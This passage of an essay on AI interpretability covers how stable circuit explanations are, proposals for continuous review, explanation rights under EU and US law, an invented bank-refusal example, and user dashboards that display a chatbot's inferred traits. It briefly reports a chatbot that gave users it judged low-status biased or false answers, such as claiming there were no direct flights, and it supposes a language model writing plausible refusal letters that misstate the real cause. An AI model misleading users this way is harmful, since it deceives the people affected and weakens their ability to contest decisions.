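Mahale expects critics to first attack the study's rule for turning circuits into statements. The rule requires a boundary between "sparse" and "moderate", and a convenient choice could create disagreement. Mahale therefore tried nine other sets of boundaries, and the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%, which suggests that the original choice did not create the disagreement. The content of the statements remains a concern, because a provider might never choose to describe a model by the layers that contribute most, and nobody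 has measured how stable an account of the steps in the computation would be.

There is a deeper objection, that different circuits might do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had found circuits with different connections that carried out the same computation. If all 7,561 specifications led to equivalent circuits, the flip rate would only measure which of several equally good descriptions an analyst happened to find. Mahale tested this by comparing the sentences that each pair of circuits got right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, but circuits that have nothing to do with each other would often agree too. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of sentences. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

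kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. The circuits in the study scored 0.015, so they weren't interchangeable.

Mahale concludes that the analysts did not simply describe the same mechanism in different words. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because two incomplete fragments of a single mechanism could also fail on different sentences, especially if an analyst has overwritten most of the surrounding network. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator, since it is still misleading for a provider to file a fragment as the whole explanation.

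### Reviewing that continues after publication

Peer review doesn't reliably catch such conflicts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study later showed that each was partly right, and that their different methods had made a direct comparison impossible.

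In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed a system of continuous review to run alongside ordinary peer review. It has three parts:

- A shared platform would hold replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms, which at present are scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Anyone could comment on a finding or extend it at any time.
- Researchers would turn lessons from the platform into guidelines. Each guideline would have its own page, where people could argue about it with evidence from the experiments stored there.
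- A tracing system would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of them turned out to be wrong, the system would lower its rating of the claim and alert the people following it. AI agents could help trace long chains of claims, and people would check their work.

Some of the proposed guidelines would catch problems like those in Mahale's study. For instance, an analyst who replaces activations with ones from altered sentences should try several kinds of alteration and report how much the results vary. Lan and colleagues want such rules to be minimal, and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct. Their precedent is MIAME, a list of what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once.

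The plan depends on people doing work that brings little reward today. Lan and colleagues hope public portfolios of reviews and credit for small contributions would change this, as similar records have for programmers. They haven't yet built a community of users or tested the system.

Some researchers would reply that a method needs no further audit if it steers a model well. Lan and colleagues answer that somebody still has to define "well", and that a benchmark can miss the cases that matter in real use. Their answer matters most to an auditor whose only job is to certify the explanation itself.

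Continuous review suits research on open models much better than it suits a provider's confidential file. Outsiders can't replicate a claim about the bank's network if they can't obtain it. But the platform could show which methods give stable results on public models, so that an assessor knows how much to trust the same method on a private one. The guidelines would also need dated versions, because a file may have to remain available for ten years and a provider can't comply with a page that changes after the assessment.

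### What a standard would have to fix

Mahale proposes a procedure that providers could follow now. A provider would list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then report the share of the most common statement, the flip rate, how many specifications it discarded and how the results vary with circuit size. The regulator would not have to decide which analytic choices are correct.

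The weakness is that the provider draws up the list, and could include many nearly identical options and leave out the ones that disagree. The provider could also make the statement so vague that it can't fail. "The decision depends on several layers of the network" would have a share of 100% but give an overseer no useful information. Someone other than the provider therefore has to set the range of choices and the minimum content of the statement.

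A standard could also be too strict. If it dictated all seven choices, every analyst would run the same program on the same sentences and get the same circuit. The flip rate would be zero only because nobody had tried anything else. Some choices need to be fixed so that results are comparable, but analysts have to vary the others for their agreement to count as evidence for the explanation. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about audits of whether an AI system's words refer to things in the world. Two audits with different specifications can give different results for the same system, so a report has to state the specification as well as the result.

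For circuit explanations, a usable standard would have to settle at least the following:

1. The phenomenon and the range of inputs that the explanation covers.
2. Which choices every analyst must make alike. The evaluation metric is a good candidate, since it had the largest effect on the statements.
3. Which choices every analyst must vary, and over what options.
4. How large a circuit may be, how well it must perform the task by itself, and how it compares with random circuits of the same size.
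5. What the filed statement must contain, in enough detail that it could turn out to be false.
6. What share of specifications must agree, and who repeats the analysis with access to the model's parameters.

According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the 2026 amendments require the Commission to request new standards "without undue delay" to help providers meet the high-risk requirements alongside existing product laws. The provision doesn't mention circuit analysis. Researchers don't yet agree on most of these points.

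Until they do, a provider could file a narrower claim. The bank might replace a specified set of activations with those from an application that differed only in birthplace, and report how much the risk score changed across a given sample. This describes less of the network's general logic than a circuit would, but another analyst with access to the network could repeat the measurement without first finding the same circuit.

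## End users: simplifying without misleading

A regulator could check the bank's narrower claim about birthplace, but the applicant needs a different kind of explanation. End users mostly need explanations to decide whether to rely on an answer, to contest a decision, or to change how a system treats them. A patient wondering whether to believe a diagnosis needs to know if it is likely to be right. A refused applicant needs to know what the decision depended on. Someone whose chatbot keeps oversimplifying its replies needs to find out what the chatbot has assumed about them and correct that assumption.

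### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested the approximation method LIME. In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning judged a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers had deliberately trained it on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted it. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did.

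These students had technical training, so the result is limited evidence about the public. But the other two experiments used crowd workers without it. In one, the workers compared two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on test messages from the same newsgroups it had learned from, but only 57.3% on websites. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The newsgroup scores alone favored the wrong classifier, but most of the workers, who saw which words each classifier relied on, correctly picked the second. In the other experiment, workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant to religion, and classifiers retrained without those words did much better on the websites.

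In all three experiments, the bad model's reasons looked silly once people could see them. But users more often see a single answer with a sensible-sounding reason. Recent studies of this situation measure appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

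*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of adding written explanations to an AI system's advice. People accepted correct advice in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations made people more inclined to agree with the advice, but there is no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

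The overall score for appropriate reliance rose all the same, by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The reason is arithmetic. If the advice is correct in a share p of cases, then

appropriate reliance = p × (acceptance of correct advice) + (1 − p) × (rejection of wrong advice)

and, taking the measured rates at face value, the explanations change it by

4.7p − 2.3(1 − p) percentage points

The gain is positive whenever the advice is correct more than about a third of the time, and it is 3.3 points for a system that is right in 80% of cases. An explanation that merely persuades people will therefore seem to help with any reasonably accurate system, unless researchers report the two rates separately.

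Persuasion is riskier for people who know little about AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often participants switched to an AI suggestion that differed from their first choice. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched 73.3% of the time. People with experience switched to wrong suggestions 36.9% of the time and to correct ones 51.1% of the time, so they showed some ability to tell the two apart. But bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, at 59.0%. The best format may therefore differ between groups, so a bank that chose a format because it suited its own staff could easily choose the worst one for its customers.

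Expertise in the subject also helps, but not always. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made more wrong decisions when they received wrong suggestions about tutoring than when they received none, whether the suggestions came as bare labels, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Overall, lay participants followed wrong suggestions more than tutors did, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the suggestions came with written reasoning alone.

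Longer explanations don't solve this problem. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants became more confident in an AI's answers as the explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also reports that explanations can help when they make clear where the model's reasoning differs from the person's own. This fits the 2016 results, since people can compare the model's reliance on snow with what they know about wolves.

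These studies used text, highlighting and charts, so they don't show how people would respond to a mechanistic explanation. But a mechanistic explanation for laypeople would have to take one of the same forms, and even an accurate one wouldn't make a wrong answer less persuasive.

### What a refused applicant can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, they can also give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

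In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what that information must contain. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough. She asked a second court to enforce that decision, and it asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

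The Court, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, because she couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data about them. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

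The ruling thus requires an explanation to be intelligible, which the formula isn't, and to describe what was "actually applied", which excludes a plausible story that the system didn't follow.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, which in our example is the bank. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". An unsigned guide for companies, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that this right also applies when a person made the decision with the system's help, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only fully automated ones. The bank would therefore have to explain what its manager did with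 the score.

It is unclear when applicants can start using this right. The guide gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves Article 86 unchanged. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027, and the right may have nothing to apply to until they take effect. The exemption for systems already on the market also applies to this right.

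In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant missed its qualifying score or failed to meet its internal standards. It must give reasons it actually considered. "Your risk value was 0.794" would not be enough, but "your debts are too high for your income" could be, if it reflects how the system produced the score.

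None of these laws asks for a circuit diagram, but all of them require the stated reasons to match the decision.

### One refusal at three levels

The following case and its figures are invented. A bank uses a network to give each application a risk value, and refuses those above 0.700. One applicant, who has debts of €14,000 and missed two payments in the past year, receives a value of 0.794. The bank's engineers change one fact at a time on the form and rerun the network after each change.

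| Change to the application | New risk value |
|---|---|
| Debts of €6,000 instead of €14,000 | 0.610 |
| No missed payments instead of two | 0.655 |
| The birthplace that gives the lowest value | 0.774 |

They also run interchange interventions, which copy internal activations from one application into another. The bank can then describe the refusal at three levels of detail:

- **For the developer:** "Twelve units in the fourth layer compare debts with income. Copying their activations from an identical application with debts of €6,000 lowers the risk value from 0.794 to 0.610, the same as changing the form. Eight other units do the same for missed payments and lower it to 0.655. Changing the birthplace lowers it to 0.774 at most, through units that we have not identified."
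- **For the auditor:** "Debts of €6,000, or no missed payments, would each have brought the risk value below the limit of 0.700. Birthplace affected the value, but no other birthplace would have brought it below the limit by itself. The bank does not know which units carry this effect."
- **For the applicant:** "We refused your application because our system's estimate of your risk was above our limit. It would have been below the limit if your debts had been €6,000, or if you had missed no payments in the past year, with everything else the same. Your place of birth had a small effect on the estimate, but a different one would not have changed the decision by itself."

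Each coarser statement has to follow from the finer one. In other words, it must be impossible for the finer statement to be true while the coarser one is false:

situations in which the finer statement is true ⊆ situations in which the coarser one is true

If the value would have been 0.610, it would have been below 0.700, so the developer's statement guarantees that part of the auditor's. The reverse doesn't hold, because many other values are also below 0.700. If the auditor's statement follows from the developer's and the applicant's follows from the auditor's, the applicant's also follows from the developer's. Mahale built the levels of detail in the study of filed statements this way, so a finer statement refines the coarser one and never contradicts it.

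Other researchers describe simplification as a trade-off. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite Anders Søgaard's proposal to choose the explanation that minimises a weighted sum:

weight × (difference between explanation and model) + size of explanation

The most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, but nobody could take that in, so a usable explanation has to be simpler. It can differ from the complete description by leaving things out or by saying something false. Leaving out the twelve units does the applicant no harm, whereas a false sentence about birthplace could make them lose a discrimination claim. The rule allows the bank to leave things out but not to add anything false.

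### Simplifications that break the rule

Suppose the bank shortens the last sentence it gives the applicant to "We did not take your place of birth into account." The finer statements contradict this sentence, even though a difference of 0.020 may look small enough to round to zero. If another applicant had somewhat lower debts and a risk value of 0.712, a shift of 0.020 would turn a refusal into an approval.

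The statement "The network does not discriminate by birthplace" breaks the rule in a different way, because one application can't support a claim about all of them. An auditor would need the results for many applicants.

Telling the applicant "Reduce your debts to €6,000 and we will approve you" sounds helpful but could mislead, because the engineers only tested what would have happened to this application on the day of the decision. By the time the applicant has paid off €8,000, the bank may have retrained the network or changed its limit, and the applicant's income may have fallen.

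An explanation can follow the rule and still be unfair. The bank could delete the sentence about birthplace and everything left would still be true, but the applicant would lose the one fact that might justify a complaint. If the letter had a heading such as "Everything that affected your score", the omission would make it false. The bank should therefore apply the rule to what readers will naturally conclude as well as to the sentences themselves, and test this by asking some readers what they concluded.

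The rule also doesn't guarantee that the most detailed statement is true. Two competent analysts can find different circuits for the same behaviour, so the bank may be wrong about its twelve units. The applicant's statement is safer because it depends only on changing the form and rerunning the network, which anyone with access to the network can do without agreeing on a circuit.

### Displays of what a model assumes about its user

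People who want to change how a chatbot treats them have to know what it has assumed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a system called TalkTuner to show them. Beside an ordinary chat window, it displays the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for how confident the model is. It works as follows:

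1. After each message, the program appends a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and records the model's activations at the end of it.
2. Linear probes turn these activations into the percentages on the display.
3. If the user corrects an estimate, the program adds a direction for the chosen category to the activations in ten of the model's layers, and the model answers again.

To check that the controls worked, the researchers set opposite values for each trait and asked the model 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 matched the answers to their settings correctly in 93–100% of cases. Some effects were troubling. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

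Nineteen people then tried the system, most of them with a background in science or technology. After six turns of conversation, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Nearly half of the participants discovered biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got eight days after setting his status to low. A woman found she got better answers when she told the system she was a man.

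A display can help someone understand a model's behaviour by correctly reporting its guess about the user, even when that guess is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The 78% therefore measures how well the model guessed, not how faithfully the display reported its guesses.

Participants liked the controls, and five said they preferred them to typing a long description of themselves. But five were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Appropriately, their trust rose when the guesses were correct and often fell when they found stereotypes.

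Later displays have shown the model's own traits instead of the user's. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. One group used a familiar chat window, and the other used the same window with a circular chart of traits such as empathy and sycophancy, which the program read from the model's activations. People misjudged 11 of the 15 analysable traits, so they had something to learn from the chart. Yet those who saw it didn't revise their instructions more often than the control group, design different chatbots or become more confident in predicting unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards than the control group did, although the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. They also rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, which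 is a reason not to judge explanations by whether people like them.

The same researchers had more success in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026). They computed a score for each of six traits:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the activation just before the model replies, and v is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. The score measures how far a extends in the direction of v, in units of v's length. The 246 participants chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot on each trait. Some saw no scores, some saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and the rest saw a chart that changed with every message.

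People who saw either chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the scores, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. Only the control group became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour, even though their ratings were no better.

The study's definition of accuracy is a problem. The researchers compared people's ratings with the scores shown on the charts, so a participant could do well by remembering the chart. They reply that people had to combine many readings over the conversation, which is true, but people who saw the readings still had an advantage. One participant ignored the chart, read the replies and rated the chatbot as highly empathetic. The researchers counted this as a large error because the internal score was negative throughout. But if the replies were kind, the participant may have been right about what mattered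 in that conversation. To show that such a display protects people, researchers would need to test whether it helps users notice harmful replies or predict them before they appear.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a more ambitious design that has not been built, an application called Latent Mirror that would cover months of conversations. A user could ask why the assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and short walks. The application would find the past conversations and internal features that might be responsible, and let the user change the underlying assumption. Its answer would be a causal claim about the model, so it would need the same tests as any other such claim. Without them, the user might change an assumption that had not caused the recommendations.

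### Do end users need mechanisms?

Many researchers think end users have little use for mechanistic explanations. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, list circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders as suitable only for developers. For people affected by decisions, they recommend counterfactuals, which state what would have led to a different result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses the example of credit scoring, argues for justifiable AI instead. An accurate explanation can reveal an indefensible decision. If the network penalises applicants for their birthplace, they need a new decision more than a description of the units involved.

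Testing may also make explanations unnecessary for end users. Most patients take medicines without knowing how they work, because someone has tested them. This argument is largely right when users are deciding whether to rely on an answer. The user studies suggest that explanations often persuade people without improving their judgement, whereas a figure for how often the system is right in similar cases is at least relevant to the decision. But Schuster and Boge point out that it is unclear when testing has been sufficient and varied enough. The religion classifier passed its test, scoring 94.0% on familiar messages, and only the words it relied on showed that it would fail on websites.

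A stated reason helps someone contest a decision only to the extent that it reflects the mechanism behind the decision. Suppose the bank has a language model write refusal letters from the application forms alone, without any evidence from the network. The letters would probably cite debts, and most people would believe them. If the refusal actually depended on the applicant's postcode, the applicant might pay off the debts and be refused again. A human reviewer would also miss the problem, because they would check whether debts are a lawful reason for refusal and never look at the postcode.

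This reply shows that the reason must be causally linked to the decision, but not that anyone has to describe the mechanism. For the applicant with debts of €14,000, changing the form was enough to test that link. Internal evidence becomes necessary when nobody can fully change the relevant fact in the input. If the application includes a letter in the applicant's own words, deleting the birthplace may leave traces of it in the phrasing, much as traces of Russian survived in translated prompts. The bank could then see no change in the risk value and wrongly tell the applicant that birthplace had no effect. To find out whether it did, the bank's engineers would have to look for birthplace in the network's activations, alter it there and check whether the risk value changes.
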